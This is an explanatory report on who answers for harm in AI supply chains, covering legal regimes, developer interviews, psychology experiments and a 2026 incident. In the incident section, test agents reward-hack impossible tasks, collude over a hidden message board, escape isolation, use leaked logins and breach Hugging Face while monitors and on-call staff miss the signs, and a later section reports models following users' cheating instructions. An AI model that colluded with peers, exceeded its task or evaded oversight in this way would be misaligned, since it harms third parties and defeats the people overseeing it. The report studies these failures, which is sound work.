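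Even if the companies knew each other's names, they would need to know both how a system was built and how people will use it to assess a risk. According to Cobbe and colleagues, often nobody knows both. Testing each part separately doesn't solve this. Suppose Z's checker finds 99% of the allergens in full ingredient lists, but Y's descriptions mention only half of the allergens in a product. Together, the two agents will catch about 49.5% of them, and neither company would learn this from its own tests.

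A supply chain can also change from one run to the next, depending on the data, so its full structure may become clear only after it has produced a result. If the usual dressing had been in stock, X's agent would not have called Y or Z. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues noted that relationships between pairs of companies tend to last, because an application usually keeps using the same provider. An agent that picks providers from a directory makes these relationships less stable, since it may choose a different allergen checker tomorrow.

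*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty and gives three reasons why a business using AI may not learn of a risk in its supply chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when their technologies interact. The lunch order is an example of the third. Y and Z had disclosed the limits of their agents, but nobody had compared the two documents.

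*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who has a stake in AI supply chains, blames poor record-keeping and a lack of common standards for what it calls a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly hold another responsible. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) rated four kinds of decision system by whether they could supply six kinds of evidence about a decision. Systems that follow fixed rules could fully supply five of the six, while AI agents that delegate to one another could not fully supply any. Solozobov based these ratings on an analysis of designs, using the paper's own criteria, and did not inspect systems in use.

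According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between these organisations. In some cases, a regulator has held a company in the middle of a chain accountable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions that the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting automated calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden.

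### Where developers place the responsibility

When nobody has the job of checking how the parts combine, the people who build them may not take it on either. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who develop AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

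People who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment that a buyer uses to produce gun barrels. Another had assembled a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework under it, and he expected whoever used his work to deal with biased translations, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down the chain, a technical lead whose company built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from users. He also distrusted Facebook, which owned the platform his product depended on.

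Widder and Nafus explain this partly by modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a developer can use one without knowing how it works inside. This is usually good engineering, but it encourages developers to treat everything outside their own part as outside their responsibility. Y's developers could truthfully say that they find products, Z's that they check text, and X's that they connect the two. Widder and Nafus took the translation engineer's remark as a sincere statement of fact, not an attempt to escape blame. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares these attitudes to how OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the working conditions of a subcontractor's employees who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT.

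Some of the interviewees did act. One watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the "object tracking" software would also record their breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using the company's software. The virtual-reality company vetted its buyers, although its technical lead said it could not meet them in person if it had many more.

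These examples suggest that developers take more responsibility when they can see how people will use their work. The study is small and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, so it can't show how common this is. It also took place before agents commonly chose one another. If X's agent finds Z's checker in a directory and nobody at X contacts Z, Z's developers can't vet the buyer.

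### When errors count as normal

If the supplier's description had mentioned sesame paste and Z's agent had missed it, Z might answer that no checker is perfect and that the agent's error rate was within the published limit. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this a stronger excuse than the older claim that all software has bugs. Their example is a tumour detector with 94% accuracy, whose makers could excuse every missed tumour by saying they had predicted a 6% error rate.

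But some people chose that error rate, and others chose where to rely on the checker. A checker that misses 6% of allergens may be good enough for suggesting recipes and far too unreliable for confirming an allergic customer's meal. If Z published the figure honestly, the questionable decision was X's. Likewise, in the original example, an agent could have "worked as specified" even if somebody wrote the specification carelessly.

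Cooper and colleagues also warn that companies can scapegoat the human user, citing Tesla's responses to accidents involving its Autopilot driving system. X could likewise argue that the caterer should have read the label. That would be fair if X had told the caterer that the assistant did not verify ingredients, but not if X had advertised that the assistant handled allergies.

Machine learning also involves people further back in the chain. Y and Z may both have adapted a model that a larger company trained with contributions from many people. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing a harm through such a system a solvable technical problem. In the lunch order, the few messages between the agents would be enough to show what went wrong, if somebody had kept them.

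Their proposals fit the example less well. They recommend auditing each stage of development, not just at the end. In the example, every stage would pass, so an auditor would also have to test what happens when one company's output becomes another's input. They also favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, but a court would first have to decide whether that was X, which could change the rule, or the caterer, which could read the label.

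### California's ban on blaming the AI

The companies might instead say that the agents chose one another and that no person decided anything. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became Assembly Bill 316, reported no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It described one attempt, by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

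Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from raising the defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The caterer and all three software companies fit that description, though the caterer might deny having "used" agents it had never heard of. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. But under its wording, every defendant who fits the description seems to lose it.

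Her objection about proof is stronger. The customer still has to prove every element of her claim, and the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, which business groups had feared the bill would exclude. The law stops the companies from blaming the AI, but they can still make partly true arguments against one another. Z can argue that X misread its reply, X that Y's description was misleading, and Y that nobody mentioned an allergy.

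Under product liability law, the maker of a finished product can be liable for harm from its components, but the law assumes that someone chose those components in advance. Srinivasan points out that X never specified Y or Z. X did let its agent choose partners and decided which directory the agent could choose from, so treating X as the assembler would extend the law only slightly.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

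The EU AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and supply it under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. In the example, X is a provider and the caterer is a deployer. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an assistant that takes lunch orders probably isn't one.

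Suppose instead that X's agent screened job applicants and passed their CVs to agents from Y and Z. Once the high-risk rules apply, X would have to assess its system before selling it. Article 25 of the Act would also require a written agreement between X and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access that X needs. X can make such agreements with suppliers it picks in advance, but not with a company that its agent discovers halfway through a task. Srinivasan concludes that responsibility is spread among the companies. The Act could also be read as allowing X's agent to call only companies with which X already has an agreement. On that reading, X must control the choice of partners, but the Act still wouldn't specify who compensates a rejected applicant.

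Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of the Act because a business that put an AI service to a new, high-risk use could become responsible for how another company had trained and tested it. Article 25 still moves the provider's duties to that business, but now requires the original provider to cooperate and share information. However, the original provider need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

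### Contract terms that pass responsibility on

Companies can do much the same through ordinary contracts. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of AI services disclaim responsibility for what happens when others use the services, while keeping the right to change or withdraw them. Smaller customers usually have to accept standard terms. Software companies in the 1990s also disclaimed responsibility, but they sold copies that ran on the buyer's computer, whereas a provider today typically runs the system itself and so keeps control of it.

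Suppose Y's and Z's terms make whoever calls their agents solely responsible for checking the results, and X's terms make the caterer solely responsible for every order the assistant confirms. Responsibility then falls on the caterer, which knows the least about the software. These terms would not normally prevent the customer from suing X, Y or Z, because she never agreed to them. But they would affect which company ends up paying, particularly if the caterer has agreed to reimburse X for claims.

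Courts do not always accept a contract's description of who is responsible. In data protection cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union has consistently looked at who actually controls the processing of personal data. But somebody has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate, and a small caterer may not be able to afford to.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest that a responsibility should be clear, appropriate to the context, possible for the party to carry out, and compatible with the party's other duties. By these criteria, the caterer can reasonably be responsible for reading labels before serving food to someone with an allergy, and it was careless not to. It can't be responsible for testing agents it has never heard of. X could have tested its assistant with incomplete descriptions before selling it, whatever X's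 terms say about the caterer.

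## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing did not keep to their specifications, unlike the agents in the lunch order. They left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They copied private data and four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI told them to do this, and by OpenAI's account, nobody there knew about the attack until a week after it ended.

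Most of the facts come from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did their research at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a research group. The two reports document the agents' part in the attack unusually well, but OpenAI's own account is almost the only source on the part that people played.

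### How the agents divided the work

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each meant to work alone. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do.

Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in software they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

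An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the board by asking for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes. The second agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that began with the second agent. Some agents became recruiters and persuaded others whose budgets had nearly run out to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group.

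The agent that gave out so much of the work did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The idea seems to have come from PHASEONE10841, which had noticed a dataset there and suggested asking whether anyone had a login. Another agent, 38148c, searched for logins, found working ones that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. When 38148c got Hugging Face's servers to release private data on 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test. JAN183411 and LILY were among the agents that took over the coordination and assigned the others to separate lines of work.

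Early on 12 July, many agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Most of the 700 agents could make the same excuse as the clerks who would each have signed the same permit. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined, so it would probably have gone much the same way without any one of them. The excuse is weaker for 38148c, because the others built on what it found, though another agent might have found the same thing a little later. PHASEONE10841 did not realise how much it had contributed. It concluded in its recorded reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when most had found its board.

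Ignorance is also a weak excuse for the agents' conduct. Their instructions allowed only one method on each task. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". A human contractor who had written down the same reasoning could not plead ignorance, though whether a program can deserve blame is a separate question.

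This account of the agents' motives is less certain than the message counts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on other agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They warn that the account may therefore be too charitable to the agents and may exaggerate how well they coordinated.

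### What OpenAI's staff had seen

Agents first used the shared software to leave one another messages during training in May. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. In its report, OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did next.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the shared software as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

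On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the software and it went down. Investigators found that the agents had gained administrator-level access. OpenAI took the software offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen the board, one of them only a week earlier. AECL had the same problem with reports of Therac-25 injuries.

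Acting on the May sighting might have made the most difference. According to OpenAI, the agents that created a new way of leaving messages in July had trained while the unintended board and the internet access were available. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more frequent as training went on. If the team that saw the signs in May had persuaded OpenAI to pause training and close the loophole, the model might not have learned to communicate this way so well.

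Stopping the June test would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the attack came from a new set of tests. But it would have forced somebody to decide whether it was safe to start again. The people who handled the outage in July faced that decision. Their rebuild erased the old messages, but agents were leaving new ones within about a day of the tests resuming. To prevent the attack, they would have had to keep the tests off or cut the agents' access to shared software entirely.

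How careless the June advice was depends on what the on-call staff could have expected. In their favour, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and agents taking a hacking test can be expected to look for weaknesses. But with the usual safeguards off, isolation was the main protection for everyone else, and the staff had evidence that it was failing. Under Thompson's standard, they needed to foresee only that kind of harm, not an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The advice therefore looks negligent, unless the staff were working under rules that told them to let tests run.

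OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that the rules were part of the problem. It now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false, and it plans to specify who has the authority to decide whether to pause. If nobody clearly had that authority in June, part of the fault lies with whoever set up the on-call system. As Thompson argued about advisers, it also matters how much influence the advice had, and OpenAI has not explained who could have overruled the advice.

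OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

### Trainers, test designers and outside firms

The people who trained the research model also contributed to the attack. During training, agents sometimes earned a reward after getting around the limits of a task, which made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI discovered how common this had become only when it reviewed the records after the attack. A decade earlier, its researchers had written about models exploiting loopholes in their rewards, so they could have expected this behavior, though perhaps not how common it would become.

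ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit by the intended method. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, about 22% of them, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. It had also given some agents far more computing time than its customers get, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Shorter tests would therefore probably have reduced the danger. Removing the unsolved tasks might also remove some that are solvable but very hard, and a company needs very hard tasks to find out how dangerous its model may be.

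Weaknesses outside OpenAI gave the agents opportunities. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the American company that made the shared software, about one flaw, but the agents later used another that nobody had known about. Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own, and some of its users had left their logins on public pages.

| Contributor | What they knew before the attack | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
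| Team that saw the signs in late May | Agents were messaging each other and reaching the internet | Warn the incident responders and ask for training to stop |
| On-call staff in June | Test agents were using a message board and exploring the internal network | Advise stopping the test |
| Leaders who handled the July outage | The agents' shared software had been seriously compromised | Keep the tests off until they understood the cause |
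| Trainers of the research model | Models tend to exploit loopholes in their rewards | Review the training records sooner |
| OpenAI's testers | The usual safeguards were off | Run fewer agents for less time, on tasks known to be solvable |
| JFrog | One flaw, from 6 July | Very little in the time available |
| Hugging Face | Nothing about the tests | Find and fix its own weaknesses earlier |
| Users with exposed logins | Possibly not that the logins were public | Keep them private or cancel them |

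The victim is again among the causes by the but-for test, as the cleaner was in the Delft example, because the agents could not have got in if Hugging Face had had no weaknesses. But any sizeable piece of software has undiscovered flaws, and nobody had warned Hugging Face that hundreds of agents with their safeguards off might look for them. OpenAI created that danger and was the only party in the table that had seen it developing.

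### One company, no names

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model had powered the agents (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating one of its own alerts, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. It told Hugging Face the same day and went public on 21 July.

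In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Corporate accountability, in Bovens's sense, therefore works well in this case, since it is clear which company to ask.

OpenAI's report does not provide individual accountability for the attack. It refers to the people who might answer for it as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the report includes essentially no reasoning by any employee. Thompson made a similar objection to the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. OpenAI may have a good reason for leaving out names, because staff who expect to be named in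 newspapers may stop reporting mistakes. But it could have explained, without naming anyone, why the on-call staff thought the June test could continue and who approved the restart on 7 July.

The outside investigators could not fill this gap because it was outside their agreed scope. They spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and so excluded the May sighting. Nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, and all seven concerned the agents or the test. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

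OpenAI also had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. Within these limits, OpenAI seems to have been generous, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting the investigators back twice when the data proved incomplete. The resulting report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It describes what the agents did but includes almost nothing about what any person decided. Several people have since called for fully independent investigations of such incidents.

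### Negligence, knowledge and intent in the lawsuits

Nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI has denied that its models had malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, so the absence of malice helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. In court, what the company knew and whether it took enough care matter more than malice.

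Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026 under the state's anti-hacking law and Unfair Competition Law. LASST holds that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also argues that OpenAI deliberately disabled its cyber safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the suit baseless.

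LASST goes further and alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own report supports part of this, because some staff knew in May and June that agents were communicating and escaping their limits. But it contains no sign that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. LASST will have a difficult case if the court requires OpenAI to have known about that particular intrusion, and a much easier one if it is enough that OpenAI knew agents were already escaping their limits.

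Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued soon afterwards and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. The suit also describes several dozen other attempted hacks as happening "without the Defendants' knowledge". Florida treats the company's ignorance as the failing, which is nearly the reverse of LASST's theory. Its suit is also the only one over the agents' hacking that names an individual, which follows Bovens's hierarchical model. Neither of the August reports shows what Altman knew before the attack.

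California's own suit followed on 16 November, after a subpoena in October. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs beforehand. These are different faults, because someone who ignores a warning has understood it and taken the risk, while someone who misses it may only have been careless or may never have received it. By OpenAI's account, the on-call staff came closer to ignoring the signs, and the leaders who handled the outage came closer to missing them. The state does not have to choose between these descriptions as long as it is suing the company as a whole, and it blames an "internal culture" that puts growth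 ahead of safety.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's description of the attack as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Both can be true, since OpenAI's staff may have failed to prevent something that none of them ordered. Although California bans blaming the AI, OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other laboratories reported similar incidents, but mostly after OpenAI's disclosure. If their tests were just as loosely guarded, OpenAI's practice was common, but it could still have been careless.

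California says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public. Only the incidents before July could show that the attack was foreseeable, while later ones are relevant to whether OpenAI's repairs have worked.

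California is asking for court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how violations are counted when many agents act together. It would be $200,000 per defendant if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, and $1.75 million if each of 700 agents' break-ins did. An order to change its testing would matter more than either sum to a company of OpenAI's size.

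Hugging Face has not sued. According to Punto Informatico's *Attacco contro Hugging Face*, LASST is asking only for an injunction and its legal costs, so it is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face or for the customers whose data the agents read. Hugging Face may prefer to settle such matters privately, since it worked with OpenAI on the response.

Some regulators may have no power over what happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that European incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. In August, a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said OpenAI had "released" the model. OpenAI says it never released the model and that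 the harm came from an internal test.

By mid-November no court had ruled on any of the claims. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The complaint is against two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. If the case proceeds and a judge orders OpenAI to hand over its internal records, the state may learn who advised letting the June test continue and who approved the restart in July.

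## Experiments on people who share a task with machines or other people

Even complete records from OpenAI might not show why several people can see a warning sign and each leave it to someone else. One possible explanation is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for acting when others could act too.

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from the American psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. In an experiment they published in 1968, students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, began to sound as if the speaker was having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure was over, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The students could not see what the others were doing, so each could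 assume somebody had already reported it.

These students had not caused the emergency, whereas people in a problem of many hands have contributed to the harm. But diffusion of responsibility may affect people's actions as well as their failures to act. The review *Social Agency as a continuum* links it to aggression and risk-taking, and suggests that people may feel less control over their actions when others are involved.

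### How researchers measure the sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt, or how responsible they felt for the result. However, they may give the answer they think they should give. For example, a person who has just ordered someone to hurt a stranger may say she feels responsible even if she doesn't, because she knows she should.

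Intentional binding is a less direct measure of the sense of agency. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the time between them. People usually judge the interval to be shorter when they chose to press the key than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. If the tone always comes after 500 milliseconds and someone's average estimate is 440 milliseconds in one condition and 490 in another, researchers conclude that the sense of agency was stronger in the first. The estimates are informative only when compared across conditions, since some people guess high and others low.

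### Sharing a game with a person or a robot

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, asked whether diffusion of responsibility is an excuse people make afterwards or a change in how they experience their own actions. Participants played a game sometimes alone and sometimes with another player, with the same control over the outcome either way. They reported feeling less agency when the other player was there. An electrical brain response to learning the outcome was also weaker, which the researchers took as a sign that participants were monitoring the outcome less.

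In a follow-up, *Losing Control in Social Situations*, participants had to stop a balloon from inflating and lost points in the process. The more points they lost, the less agency they reported. If they had been using the other player as an excuse, that player's presence should have mattered most after the biggest losses, but it lowered their agency ratings however much they had lost. The researchers therefore think the effect begins while people plan and carry out the action. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, an experiment with 40 people, found similar evidence. Participants claimed more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but this bias was no larger when they had shared the decision.

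Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, replaced the other player with Cozmo, a small commercial robot. In the task, described in an earlier version of the work, *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction*, participants gave up points to stop a balloon before it burst. In half of the rounds, only they could stop it. In the other half, the robot could stop it too, and participants felt less agency. Participants' sense of agency did not fall when an air pump had the same influence on the balloon. In a third experiment, the robot and a human partner reduced participants' sense of agency by similar amounts.

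Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether people see the machine as acting on its own intentions. If they are right, an AI agent that plans its own steps should have a stronger effect than a tool that only follows instructions. Nobody has shown this for most kinds of work with AI, and *Owning what one did not make*, an article about creative work with AI, calls it a hypothesis.

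### Levels of cockpit automation

In these games, participants felt they had less control than they did. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) instead varied how much control people had. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft and had to change its heading when another aircraft was in the way. The autopilot had four settings.

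| Setting | Who chose the new heading | Who entered it | Who pressed the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least automated | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Fully automated | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the button press and a message saying whether the conflict was resolved. In the fully automated setting they had no button to press, so a light and sound marked the start of the interval. After nine manoeuvres at one setting, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the result. With each step up in automation, the estimates became longer and the ratings lower. The difference in the estimates disappeared at the shortest of the three delays.

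The ratings were reasonable, since participants did contribute less as the autopilot took over. The third setting is the most relevant to a chain of people and machines, because many arrangements rely on a person to approve what software has already decided. Nothing happened in that setting until the participant pressed the button, so by the but-for test she was as much a cause as in the first setting, although she felt less like the cause.

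*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed losing the sense of agency as one reason why operators fail to take back control when automation breaks down. It cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as cases where operators may have been unable to take back control. Berberian and colleagues measured what participants felt rather than how well they flew, so their study did not test this explanation.

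### Giving orders, obeying them and passing them on

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested how the sense of agency changes when one person decides and another acts. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one key to give the victim a painful electric shock or another to spare her, and earned five cents for each shock. In one condition, the executor chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander gave an order every time and earned the same five cents. The commander and executor both estimated the interval between the executor's keypress and a tone.

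| Role | How responsible participants felt | Average estimate of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Executor choosing freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Executor following orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander only watching | Not reported | 475 ms |

Following orders roughly halved the responsibility executors said they felt and lengthened their estimates. The commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave orders or only watched. By this measure, the agency executors lost did not pass to the commanders, and neither felt much agency. But the commanders rated themselves almost as responsible as someone acting alone. Caspar and colleagues suspect the commanders gave the answer they thought they should.

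The estimates also have a weakness, because the commanders were judging an interval that began with someone else's keypress. In a second experiment, with 33 women, the commanders sent their orders by pressing their own key. Their estimates again did not depend on whether the executor had to obey, but the interval now included the executor's reaction time, which made it longer and more variable.

The second experiment also hid the commander's order from the victim, so she could not tell whether the commander or the executor had chosen a shock. In the first, she always knew. Executors who were free to choose gave an average of 36 shocks in 60 trials, compared with 29 in the first experiment, while the number that commanders ordered hardly changed. The researchers think the executors may have hidden their own choices behind the commander's. They had not predicted this, and the two experiments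 involved different people, so it needs a direct test. If it holds up, it would be worrying for AI supply chains, where the injured person usually cannot tell which company made the decision.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants either decided for themselves and sent their orders to a person or a mechanical device, or acted as intermediaries and passed the experimenter's orders on to a person. The first study had 40 participants and the second had 48.

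| Position | Felt responsibility, first study | Felt responsibility, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to a machine | 82% | 86% |
| Giving orders to a person | 81% | 76% |
| Passing orders on to a person | 56% | 56% |

People who only passed on orders felt much less responsible, even though their key presses led to real shocks for the victim. But ten participants in each study refused to pass on some of the orders to give a shock, so a person in the middle of a chain can still interrupt it.

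The result for the machine seems to contradict the experiments with Cozmo. Participants felt no less responsible when a machine was the executor, and in the second study they felt more responsible. Their brains also responded more strongly to the victim's pain. The difference is probably that Cozmo could act by itself, while the device only pressed the button it was told to press, so participants had nobody to share the responsibility with. An AI agent can resemble either, depending on how much its user leaves it to decide.

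### Cheating through a program

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let a machine work out how to achieve a goal, which none of the experiments above did. They used a common test of honesty. Each of 597 participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls were the same for everyone and added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them.

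| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| The participant chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to use the program, had nearly the same results. Participants cheated most when they could profit from a lie without spelling it out. The measure is strict because it counts any dial setting short of full accuracy as cheating, and some people may have seen a middle setting as a harmless compromise. Still, the choice resembles that of a merchant who tells pricing software to maximise profit without asking how it will do so.

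The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human helper and for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask the model for significantly more of it than the person. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants asked the model for slightly more cheating, telling it to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for a human helper.

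The larger difference was in what the helpers did. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls to the end of the user's instructions worked best. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die task. This is a problem for developers because they can't write a separate ban for every possible fraud.

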